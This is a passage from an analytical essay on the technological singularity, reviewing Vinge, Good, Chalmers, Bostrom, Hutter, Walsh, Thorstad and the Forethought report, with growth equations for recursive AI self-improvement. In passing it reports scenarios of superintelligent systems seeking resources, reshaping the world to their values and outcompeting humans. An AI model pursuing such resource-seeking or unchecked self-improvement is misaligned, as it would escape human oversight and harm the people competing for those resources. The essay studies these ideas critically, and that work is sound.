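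Vinge came to the subject through the difficulty of describing the future. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to stay consistent with known science, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years away, but their extrapolations now put it in the near future. Vinge partly avoided the problem in his novels by inventing the "Slow Zone", a region of space where technical progress levels off within a few hundred years. His difficulty was real, but it is poor evidence of a break in history. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Damien Sullivan imagined humans dissolving into a soup of shared thinking abilities. He wrote that a novelist would be lost, while an economist might observe only a modest rise in output. A planner is also better placed than a novelist, since a city can prepare for a flood without knowing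 what it will look like in each house.

### Forecasts of utopia and extinction

The economist Robin Hanson organized *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) because he thought that conversations about the idea never stayed on one topic long enough to test the idea. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge, and 13 did. Vinge had expected them to doubt that machines could equal people, but most of the criticism was about his claim that the future becomes unknowable.

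In *Singularity and Predictability*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates three claims that Vinge treats as one: that progress will become almost vertical, that superintelligence will arrive, and that what follows will be unpredictable. Bostrom points out that the last claim means nobody can know what the later world will be like, not just that we happen to know little about it. If that is true, people have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since they cannot tell which of their present actions would help.

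If nothing after the Singularity can be predicted, most of what people want to say about it is therefore ruled out. People who accept this view cannot promise immortality, warn of extinction, or even give odds on either. Vinge's own paper discusses both possibilities. It also says that progress will be faster and that minds will merge and split over high-bandwidth links, and its statement that the human era will end is itself a forecast about the world after the Singularity.

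Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* argues that a forecast of profound change can be confident even when the details are uncertain. It gives the example of a nuclear bomb wired to a random radioactive trigger. Nobody can say when the bomb will go off, but it is still urgent to do something about it. The example supports the claim, but it works because physicists know what a nuclear explosion does. With superhuman minds, it is also uncertain whether the change will be good or bad.

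Bostrom thought people could predict a good deal. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also argued that such minds would shape the world to fit their values, which they would get from the people who built them. A forecaster could then list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out where each would lead. Bostrom calls this the "track hypothesis", because the world would settle on one of a few tracks. He acknowledges that this reasoning assumes the builders make no serious mistake. Even then, it may be very hard to work out what arrangement of matter would best serve a given value, but a forecaster could start this way without superhuman intelligence.

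Nielsen argued more modestly that some prediction would still be possible. Predicting means giving some futures a higher probability than others. People could do this before the 1996 American presidential election without being certain that Clinton would win. Physics already rules out some futures. Signals almost certainly cannot travel faster than light, and quantum mechanics rules out a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Physicists noticed the second limit only in 1982, although it follows from facts known since the 1920s, so people may still discover other limits on what any mind can do.

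Vinge liked to compare people's understanding of superhuman minds with a goldfish's understanding of people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all. He argued that people, who can think abstractly and have sciences of mind, should be able to grasp the general nature of a cleverer mind if somebody explains it. The programmer Hal Finney argued that even an insect's model of people can be accurate about the one thing it needs to predict. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it flies away from large animals, some of which do try to catch it.

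Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He kept his belief in unknowability as an intuition but defended a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson accepted, in a post headed *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Nine days later he complained that Vinge's concept seemed to amount to "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a little unfair, because Vinge's claim was about how well we could understand the changes, not how big they would be. The milder claim is more plausible than the original, but it is harder to test because Vinge offered no way to measure understanding.

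### Earlier people could not foresee us either

A farmer in 1300 could not have predicted railways, antibiotics or the stock exchange. If a failure of prediction is enough to make a singularity, the industrial revolution was one, and there may have been several. Sullivan argued that companies are already superhuman minds, since they can build a Boeing 747, which no single person fully understands. Another participant, Michael Lorrey, thought that people would never reach the Singularity, because as they become more intelligent they also see further ahead, so the limit of their foresight keeps moving away.

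Vinge answered that the human mind is flexible enough to accommodate past changes, but that the coming one would be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a person. His claim is then about understanding rather than foresight. A farmer from before the railways could not have predicted them, but if you showed him one and gave him a few months, he could learn how it works and drive the train. Vinge held that no amount of patient explanation would let us understand the world after the Singularity.

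This is a better thesis than the one about prediction. It distinguishes the event from the industrial revolution, and Hanson explicitly disagrees with it because he expects people could learn whatever new concepts they need. Mathematics may be the first place to test it. Hanson's view gains support if experts can understand AI-generated proofs with a normal amount of study. Vinge's view gains support if experts can verify the proofs but cannot see why the results hold, even after years of study and with help from the machines. Length alone would not support Vinge's view, because people wrote Klainerman's proof about black holes, which fills well over two thousand pages.

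### What outsiders and insiders would see

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asks who would observe the singularity. He imagines insiders, a society of software minds whose computing power keeps growing, and outsiders, ordinary people who watch at normal speed.

If the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, outsiders can at first record what happens and study it in slow motion, with a growing lag. Eventually their recorders cannot keep up, and they can measure only coarse properties such as heat. Hutter adds that the insiders have good reasons to compress their information, and perfectly compressed data look exactly like random noise. The most intelligent society in history might therefore look to outsiders like an odd physical process. If the insiders instead convert more and more matter into computers, outsiders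 will understand what is happening well enough, because they will be losing a competition for the same resources.

If the insiders' minds and surroundings speed up equally, they may notice no change except that the outside world appears to slow down. Outsiders would see the insiders speed up, and if that speed grew hyperbolically, an endless future for the insiders would fit into a finite stretch of outside time. Hutter points out that this is the reverse of falling into a black hole. An astronaut who falls in reaches the center in a finite time by his own clock, while people far away see him slow down and never quite cross the horizon.

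Hutter distinguishes between failing to understand a mind because it thinks too fast and failing because it thinks too deeply. Intelligence may have a ceiling, as it does in chess, where a perfect strategy exists. If so, and if people are not far below it, outsiders with good enough recordings could follow everything in slow motion, and the wall Vinge describes would be a limit of recording equipment. Hutter doubts that people are so close to the ceiling, but he cannot rule it out.

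Hutter also expects the insiders to become a society of resource-seekers, because where many of them compete, those that seek computing power will outlast those that do not. He could be wrong, but he reached this prediction by ordinary reasoning about selection, without being able to follow the insiders' thoughts.

### Vinge's answers to the five questions

The quantity in Vinge's claim is how well people can predict or understand human affairs. He never measures it, though somebody could, for example by recording how many years ahead forecasters do better than chance. He gives no growth law for it. He writes of "an exponential runaway", but his argument would work equally well if superhuman minds arrived slowly. He does give a clear mechanism, in which cleverer minds take over the decisions that forecasters have to predict. The threshold is the first greater-than-human intelligence, which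 he expects between 2005 and 2030, but it is unclear whether a very fast human-level mind would count.

Different evidence would refute each reading of the thesis. One successful, nontrivial forecast about a world run by superhuman minds would refute total unpredictability. The claim about understanding would fail if people could learn how such a world works through ordinary teaching. Neither test can be completed until such minds exist. Until then, the thesis depends on the case that they will arise and take over. In 1993 Vinge took the core of that case from the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

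## Good's and Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

Over several years, Good developed the argument that Vinge borrowed. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". Good (1962) described how it might start. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much on one with the latent intelligence of a baby. For a small percentage more, they could have a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it about its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far cheaper machine.

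The famous version came three years later in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. No one did, but he also guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

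Good's argument is only three sentences long and leaves a lot out. He counts design among the abilities in which the machine surpasses people, but he compares the machine with any one person, and no one person designs a computer. A machine that beats every individual engineer may still be worse at design than the company of thousands that built it, in which case it can't yet improve on itself. A defender could reply that people would run thousands of copies of the machine. That is probably right, but then an explosion needs a large supply of computers as well as a clever design. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use a more suitable comparison, describing an intelligence explosion as leading to systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole".

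Good also assumes that the process repeats. He writes that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines, but his argument supports only the first step. Although the second machine is a better designer than the first, its problem is harder because it has to improve on a better machine.

Even if every machine designs a better one, as Good says, and the process never ends, an explosion requires improvements that are large enough and come quickly enough. Good gives no reason to expect either. If each generation took ten years and was 1 percent better than the one before, the machines would be about 10 percent better after a century.

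### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, set out to make the steps explicit. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of ability. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

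1. People will build AI before long, unless what Chalmers calls a "defeater" stops them.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater prevents it.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, unless a defeater prevents it.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long, unless a defeater prevents it.

Chalmers defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. He chose these loose time frames to make the argument conservative. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

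Hanson objected that this made the conclusion too weak to be interesting, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), answers that the timing matters. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, a rate that would add 90 points in 300 years. That might take people to the level of AI+, but it is far less than the difference between a mouse and a human.

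For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that such a simulation would behave intelligently. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. By 2012 he gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligence may evolve extremely rarely, and that we would still find ourselves on a planet where it had.

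The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an "extendible method", a way of making intelligent systems that can itself be easily improved to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain simulation doesn't clearly qualify either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably does, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. If the first human-level AI is a simulated brain, Chalmers expects it to help researchers find an extendible method.

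A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ might see that creating a successor is not in its interest. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely obstacle. He does not let the term cover everything that could prevent superintelligence, because the conclusion would then be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. If intelligence has a low ceiling, for example, that does not count as a defeater, and the argument fails.

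Resource shortages are harder to classify, as Chalmers admits in a footnote. If progress stops because AI+ can't get enough electricity, one could say that a defeater has blocked its ability to design a successor, in which case the argument survives, or that AI+ never had that ability, in which case the argument has failed. Shortages of energy and money are among the most likely causes of a slowdown, so anyone testing the argument would have to decide beforehand which description applies to them.

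### The proportionality thesis

The third premise states Good's original idea. Chalmers supports it with his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. So if one system is 10 percent more intelligent than another, the best system it can design must be at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best the other can design.

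Suppose that people have an intelligence of 1 and can build a system with an intelligence of 1.1. If the thesis is true, this system can build one with an intelligence of at least 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, which can build one with at least 1.33, and so on. If the system at 1.1 can build nothing above 1.155, the thesis is false. This would still be progress, but a designer 10 percent more intelligent than people would have built a system only 5 percent more intelligent than the one people can build.

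Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some class of systems, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He suggests, for illustration, that 100 times human intelligence might count as superintelligence. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, reaching that level takes 49 generations.

Saying that a machine has "100 times human intelligence" requires a scale, and the result depends on the scale chosen. A hundredfold rise on one scale is a rise of only two units on its base-10 logarithm. Chalmers accepts that almost any measure on which his argument succeeds can be rescaled so that the argument fails. He wants a measure that agrees well enough with our intuitive judgments, but we have few intuitions about whether one machine is 10 percent more intelligent than another.

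Chalmers also offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. Let G be an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, so that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more still. Let H be another ability we care about, such as a specific kind of reasoning. If G explodes and enough of G always brings more of H, then H explodes too. This version avoids the dispute over whether general intelligence exists, but its defenders have to show that G and H are connected, since machines could become much better at programming without becoming any better at making peace.

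### Doubling speed in half the time

An intelligence explosion differs from a speed explosion, in which machines think faster and faster without necessarily thinking any better. Chalmers quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and AI systems as capable as human engineers take over that work. The first doubling takes them two calendar years. They now run twice as fast, so they get through the next two years of work, as they experience it, in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months. The total is

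2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years. When a doubling ends t years after the start, the machines run 4/(4 − t) times as fast as they did at the start. This is the hyperbolic law, with its singularity at year 4.

Physical limits stop the series before then. After 20 doublings only two minutes remain, and the designers have half that time to design, manufacture and install the next generation of processors. After 30 doublings they have about 0.06 seconds, which is too short for light to travel halfway around the Earth. Relativity limits how fast signals can move between components, and a finite supply of energy allows only a finite amount of computation. Chalmers accepts that the series can't continue indefinitely, but argues that speed could still rise to the physical limits, which he thinks are probably far above the speed of the brain.

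Manufacturing would probably end the series much earlier. The calculation assumes that the whole design cycle speeds up with the designers, but faster-thinking engineers don't make a chip factory run faster. If every new generation takes at least three months to manufacture, speed can double at most four times a year. That is extremely rapid exponential growth, but the speed never becomes infinite.

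A speed explosion or an intelligence explosion could happen without the other. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, adapts Vinge's dog example, noting that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. The two explosions could also happen together. If each machine took two subjective years to build a successor that was twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four calendar years. Chalmers thinks this would "truly deserve the name 'singularity'".

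### How large the later gains have to be

Putting physical limits aside, whether intelligence itself explodes depends on what happens to the size of the gains. Fifty gains of 10 percent multiply ability by 1.1^50, or about 117. But Chalmers also describes a case of diminishing returns, in which a 10 percent gain leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The result is then

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

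Every machine in this series designs a better one, and the series never ends, but no machine is ever more than about 21 percent better than the original designers.

Halving the gain each time is a harsh assumption, but much milder ones also affect the total. In every row of the table, the first gain is 10 percent and the total is a multiple of the starting level.

| Size of each gain | First three gains | After 50 generations | Upper limit |
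|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 10%, 10%, 10% | 117 | None |
| 1% smaller than the last | 10%, 9.9%, 9.8% | 45 | About 17,300 |
| 5% smaller than the last | 10%, 9.5%, 9.0% | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 10% smaller than the last | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| Half the last | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If each gain is 1 percent smaller than the last, the proportionality thesis is strictly false, but the machines still become 100 times as capable, in 65 generations instead of 49. If each gain is 5 percent smaller, they never reach that level. After three generations, the gains in these two cases differ by less than one percentage point, and nobody has a measure of intelligence precise enough to detect that difference.

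Gains can also shrink without imposing any upper limit. If ability rises by 10 percent in the first generation, 10/2 percent in the second, 10/3 percent in the third and so on, it grows without bound. But it takes about 620 generations to double, and about 6 × 10^19 to rise a hundredfold. This series would fit the description "ever more intelligent machines" even though it makes almost no progress.

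We can't tell from the verbal argument which row is right. An exchange at Berkeley that Chalmers describes shows this without numbers. A teacher in the audience asked whether the argument applied to teaching. Define a superteacher as one we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. Hardly anyone would believe this. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better teachers, and that the capacity of the human brain probably brings diminishing returns. He thinks a defender can argue that AI design is different. He may be right, but the teacher's argument has the same form as Good's, so the case for an intelligence explosion would then depend on facts about AI design.

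### McDermott and Prinz

In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly supported a singularity and about seven that wholeheartedly rejected it.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012), in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, objects that the argument is unsound because a series of increases that shrink exponentially will reach a limit. Chalmers replies that McDermott has overlooked a definition. In the formal version, a system counts as the next in the series only if it exceeds its creator by at least a fixed amount, δ, so the increases can't shrink toward zero.

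Chalmers's reply is correct, but it moves the problem to the premise that each system will create the next. If actual increases in intelligence fall below δ, the next system in the series never appears, and that premise is false. Chalmers acknowledges that the premise can be questioned and that it depends on the proportionality thesis. McDermott is right that shrinking gains would stop the explosion, though, as Chalmers says, nobody has shown that they will shrink.

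McDermott also objects that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answers that he needs an extendible method only for the short step from AI to AI+. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to keep inventing new methods.

Chalmers then argues that speed alone would almost be enough. McDermott allows that hundreds of AI+ systems might exist, and Chalmers asks him to imagine a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project did in five years. He says the gap between that being and us would be at least as wide as the gap between a human and a dog. Going from five years to one second takes about 27 doublings of speed, which the factory problem might spread over many years but would not necessarily prevent. This is probably his best answer to diminishing returns. But it changes the quantity that grows from intelligence to speed, and it works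 only for problems that more thinking can solve, since a project that has to wait for experiments can't finish in a second.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz focuses instead on the defeaters. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012), he argues that human life may end long before any singularity, partly because of Bostrom's simulation argument. If superintelligent beings are likely to exist, they probably run many simulated worlds, and we probably live in one. Our creators would then have a motive to destroy us before we built something that could threaten them. Chalmers replies that most simulations would probably run unobserved, much as scientists leave programs running overnight, and would pose little danger to their creators. Prinz also mentions disease, weapons and environmental destruction. Chalmers concedes this point, because he claims only that superintelligence will come if nothing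 of this kind prevents it.

Chalmers was disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thinks the success of his argument may largely depend on it.

### Can intelligent systems improve intelligence?

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, comes closer to the thesis. He accepts that machines will surpass people, and in 2016 he expected this within 30 or 40 years. But he thinks people might have to "program much of this painfully" themselves, with no runaway growth.

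Walsh's main objection is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving at it. A program that learns to recognize speech does not also learn to design better learning algorithms. He notes that deep learning had advanced mostly through more data and larger networks, and that people had made the improvements to the algorithms. Humans, too, can learn a new skill much more easily than they can learn to learn better, and raising one's IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a century ago.

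Walsh directs this objection at Chalmers's remark that "we" will soon be able to improve the learning algorithm behind a human-level AI. But that remark belongs to the second premise, where people still do the improving. The objection applies better to the third premise and is serious there, but it describes the systems of 2016. A system whose task is AI research would have the ability Walsh says other systems lack, and how much better its successors were at that task would then matter.

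Walsh also argues from diminishing returns. He says that if each improvement is half the last, a system will never more than double its intelligence. This holds if the first improvement adds half the original level, because the total gain is at most twice the first gain. He adds that AI research has often found easy improvements early and then struggled, and that some problems grow harder faster than even exponential progress can handle.

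Walsh and Chalmers also disagree about how much room there is above human intelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the maximum. Walsh agrees that people may be nowhere near it, but sees little reason to think that it must be far above us. Chalmers's argument doesn't show that there is room for the hundredfold rise he uses as an illustration. If the maximum were ten times human ability, evolution would have stopped well short of it, and that rise would still be impossible.

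### One example of a better designer

Chalmers offers some direct support for the proportionality thesis. He suggests that a 10 percent gain in intelligence-related abilities would probably lead to intellectual breakthroughs, and so to a gain of much more than 10 percent in the next generation. He gives the example of Turing, whose advantage in design ability over an average human seems relatively small. Yet Turing designed a computer, while the average human designs "nothing of importance".

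Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He grants that better designers once produced more than proportionate improvements, but the thesis has to hold through many rounds of self-improvement, and he has separate reasons to expect growth to slow. The Turing case is evidence about the first gain at most, and that gain is the same in every row of the table.

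Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with design ability. In his view, plenty of people in Turing's day surpassed him in intelligence but would have been far worse at designing an intelligent machine. That claim is hard to check, but Thorstad could make the same objection by pointing out that plenty of highly intelligent people can't design a computer.

Chalmers could restate the example in terms of design ability alone, since one version of his argument doesn't rely on intelligence. Thorstad thinks the example would still fail. The gap between Turing and an average person may look small by other standards, but Turing's achievements are evidence that the gap in design ability was very large. An explosion also needs designers that produce better designers, and it is not clear that the machines Turing designed could design anything.

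Thorstad's criticism removes the main evidence Chalmers gives for the proportionality thesis. This leaves the thesis as a definite claim without much support, though none of this shows that it is false.

### A claim that an optimist can reject

The quantity that grows in this argument is intelligence, or some self-amplifying ability such as programming, but the argument includes no unit for either. Each generation improves on the last by a constant or rising percentage. Whether that produces exponential or hyperbolic growth in calendar time depends on how long each generation takes. The growth comes from machines designing better machines. Chalmers puts the threshold at AI+, with superintelligence to follow within decades. He adds that the process could in principle start below the human level if a less intelligent system could improve itself.

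The third premise would be refuted if AI+ had the resources it needed and kept trying to build better successors for several decades, but the gains shrank until they had almost stopped well short of superintelligence. Weaker evidence could come much earlier, once AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors and researchers can compare the gains from one generation to the next.

Walsh expects superhuman machines by the middle of the century, with a large effect on work and war, but he doesn't accept the intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor, too, can accept that AI will keep improving and will help to build AI. None of the three has to accept that better machines will keep producing proportionately better designers all the way to superintelligence. Expecting cheaper chips, better medicines or even AI+ doesn't commit anyone to that claim.

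## Equations that say when self-improvement runs away

Whether machines that design better machines ever take off depends on how much each gain helps with the next one. People who model the process often write this as

dI/dt = a·I^p,

where I is the ability of the AI system, dI/dt is the speed at which it rises, and a is a constant that sets the initial pace. The returns exponent, p, says how strongly present ability feeds further improvement. If p is 0, a more capable system improves no faster than a less capable one. If p is 1, doubling the ability doubles the speed of improvement, and if p is 2, it quadruples the speed.

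Dividing both sides by I gives the percentage growth rate, a·I^(p−1). For p below 1, this rate falls as ability rises, so percentage growth slows. For p equal to 1, the rate stays at a, which is exponential growth. For p above 1, the rate keeps rising. The solution for any p other than 1 is

I(t) = (I0^(1−p) − a(p−1)t)^(1/(1−p)),

where I0 is the ability at the start. When p is above 1, the quantity in the outer brackets shrinks steadily towards zero. The power outside the brackets is negative, so I becomes infinite when that quantity reaches zero, at

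t* = I0^(1−p) / (a(p−1)).

In the table, I0 is 1 and a is 0.5 per year, so all three columns start out growing at 50 percent a year.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | unbounded |

The boundary at p = 1 is mathematically exact but hard to find in data. With the same start, ability becomes infinite after 20 years if the exponent is 1.1 and after 200 years if it is 1.01. Exponents of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give similar abilities after two years (2.59, 2.72 and 2.87) but very different ones by year 10 (58, 148 and 1,024).

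### Bostrom's eighteen months

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has the best-known equation of this kind, in which intelligence rises at a rate equal to "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the design effort that goes into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. If the system supplies the effort in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, p is 1 and growth is exponential. To get faster growth, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence.

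In his illustrative run, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. These figures closely fit the equation dI/dt = k·I·(1 + I), with I starting at 1. People supply a constant effort, which alone would double intelligence every 18 months, and the machine at first supplies as much. As I grows, the machine supplies nearly all the effort and p approaches 2. At 17 months, intelligence is still only about 25 times its starting level.

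Bostrom did not expect this to happen literally. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critical review of the book, quotes his warning that the assumption about recalcitrance would fail near the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". He also says the equations are "intended for illustration only". But he argues that a takeoff within days, or within months or years, is likely, and he needs evidence that recalcitrance will be low to support that claim.

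Bostrom gives five reasons to expect it. If the first human-level AI is a simulated brain, engineers could soon simplify it or run many copies. An AI system could absorb the Library of Congress. It could also run on more or faster hardware. Thorstad accepts that all three would help but sees no reason to think the gains would continue as far as superintelligence. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has had only limited benefit from it. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough, and that progress might jump once a system can apply general reasoning to its own design. Thorstad is right that these last two reasons mostly restate the hypothesis.

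Bostrom argues from history that recalcitrance falls. He supposes that roughly constant effort doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. If so, each unit of improvement became easier in proportion to the level already reached. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant and that capacity is not the same as intelligence. Both corrections are sound, but they affect the exponent very differently.

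### Thorstad's reasons to expect slower growth

Thorstad gives five general reasons for doubt. The first is that growth rarely stays exponential or hyperbolic over several orders of magnitude, so a claim that it will needs much stronger evidence than a demonstration that it is possible. This objection is strongest against the hyperbolic versions of the claim and weaker against a prediction of a few very fast years.

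Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put in far more labor and capital. He adds that machines can't escape this by being better researchers, because the problems themselves get harder.

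The semiconductor figure is weaker evidence against Bostrom's equation than it seems. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21 times, growing more than two-million-fold. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count. Thorstad is right that each doubling took more effort over time, but recalcitrance in the equation is effort per unit of improvement, and a doubling in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971. Measured that way, recalcitrance fell more than 100,000-fold. If machines had supplied the research effort in proportion to the power of their chips, p would have been about 1.8 instead of 2, and the equation would still reach infinity.

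So Thorstad's case depends on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of underground oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence rises by a fixed step each time computing power doubles, then the research effort needed for each step has risen eighteen-fold. A machine whose research effort is proportional to its intelligence would eventually slow down, because the effort required is multiplied at each step while the machine's own effort grows only by a fixed amount.

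However, a machine can do more research without becoming more intelligent. A company with a thousand times as much computing power could run a thousand copies of it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion". He points out that many recent models describe a rise in computational efficiency, and that nobody has yet properly modeled an explosion of intelligence itself. Thorstad's evidence from games and weather forecasts bears directly on intelligence, but it bears less on how much research a growing number of copies could do.

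His next reason is that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole computation runs at most ten times faster. His last reason is that every process meets physical constraints. The best circuits already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly creates heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These constraints guarantee that growth stops at some point, but we need an estimate of how much more growth is possible to know whether it stops before anything dramatic happens.

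### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, gives such estimates. It separates three ways AI could improve AI and measures progress in "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better software.

| Feedback loop | What AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow |
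|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Chip research and design | Many months to fit out factories and make new chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Building and running factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10^5 |

A "software explosion" uses only the first loop. An "AI-technology explosion" adds better chip designs, which raises the chance of acceleration to about 75 percent and the room to grow to 10^18. A "full-stack explosion" also adds robots that build the factories, which raises these figures to about 90 percent and 10^23. Davidson and colleagues call the numbers very rough, and their probabilities don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war.

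The full-stack explosion gets the highest chance because any improvement in the robots would raise the exponent above 1, unless raw materials become scarce faster than technology improves. If robots can build everything that goes into making robots, twice as many robots can build new ones twice as fast, so their number grows exponentially even if technology doesn't improve.

Software self-improvement runs away if doubling the research input more than doubles the software's efficiency. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If that larger workforce more than doubles efficiency again, the next doubling takes less time than the last. Davidson and colleagues report estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that range from 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of output per doubling of input, depending on the field. Their own preferred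 estimate, from a companion paper, is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The growth model that Ord describes converts these estimates into the returns exponent, p. If the stock of chips is fixed and researchers never duplicate one another's work, p equals 2 minus the reciprocal of the number of doublings. An estimate of 1.2 gives an exponent of about 1.17, and the ends of the range, 0.4 and 3.6, give −0.5 and 1.7. Duplicated work moves each exponent closer to 1 but never past it.

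The published evidence is compatible with exponents of 1.17, 1 and −0.5, which imply very different outcomes. Suppose that software efficiency triples every year with human researchers, roughly the recent pace, and that automation makes the initial progress ten times faster. With an exponent of 1.17, efficiency would reach infinity in about six and a half months. With an exponent of exactly 1, it would take two and a half years to grow 10^12-fold and use up all the room for improvement. With an exponent of −0.5, it would grow only about twelvefold in those two and a half years.

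The middle case matters because nothing in it accelerates after the initial jump. Davidson and colleagues accept this and would still call it an intelligence explosion if progress became fast enough, though they set no threshold. They find three scenarios fairly plausible: a gradual full-stack explosion, a software explosion that stalls after a gain of about 1,000-fold, and a rapid one that gains a million-fold or more and shortens the delays in the other loops.

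### Do experiments hold everything up?

The estimate of 1.2 includes only thinking. AI researchers also need chips for experiments, and the stock of chips hardly grows in a software explosion. If automation produces a million AI researchers who share the chips that now serve a few thousand people, most of them could spend their time waiting. Thorstad's rule about slow steps applies here too. If experiments take half of a research project's time, infinitely fast thinking only doubles the pace.

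Defenders of a software explosion can reply that better researchers would choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones, and stop those that were going badly. More efficient software would also let the same chips run more experiments. This reply works if the results of small experiments also hold for large models. It is much weaker if some results appear only at full size, because the best models keep getting bigger and each experiment on them still takes a lot of computing power.

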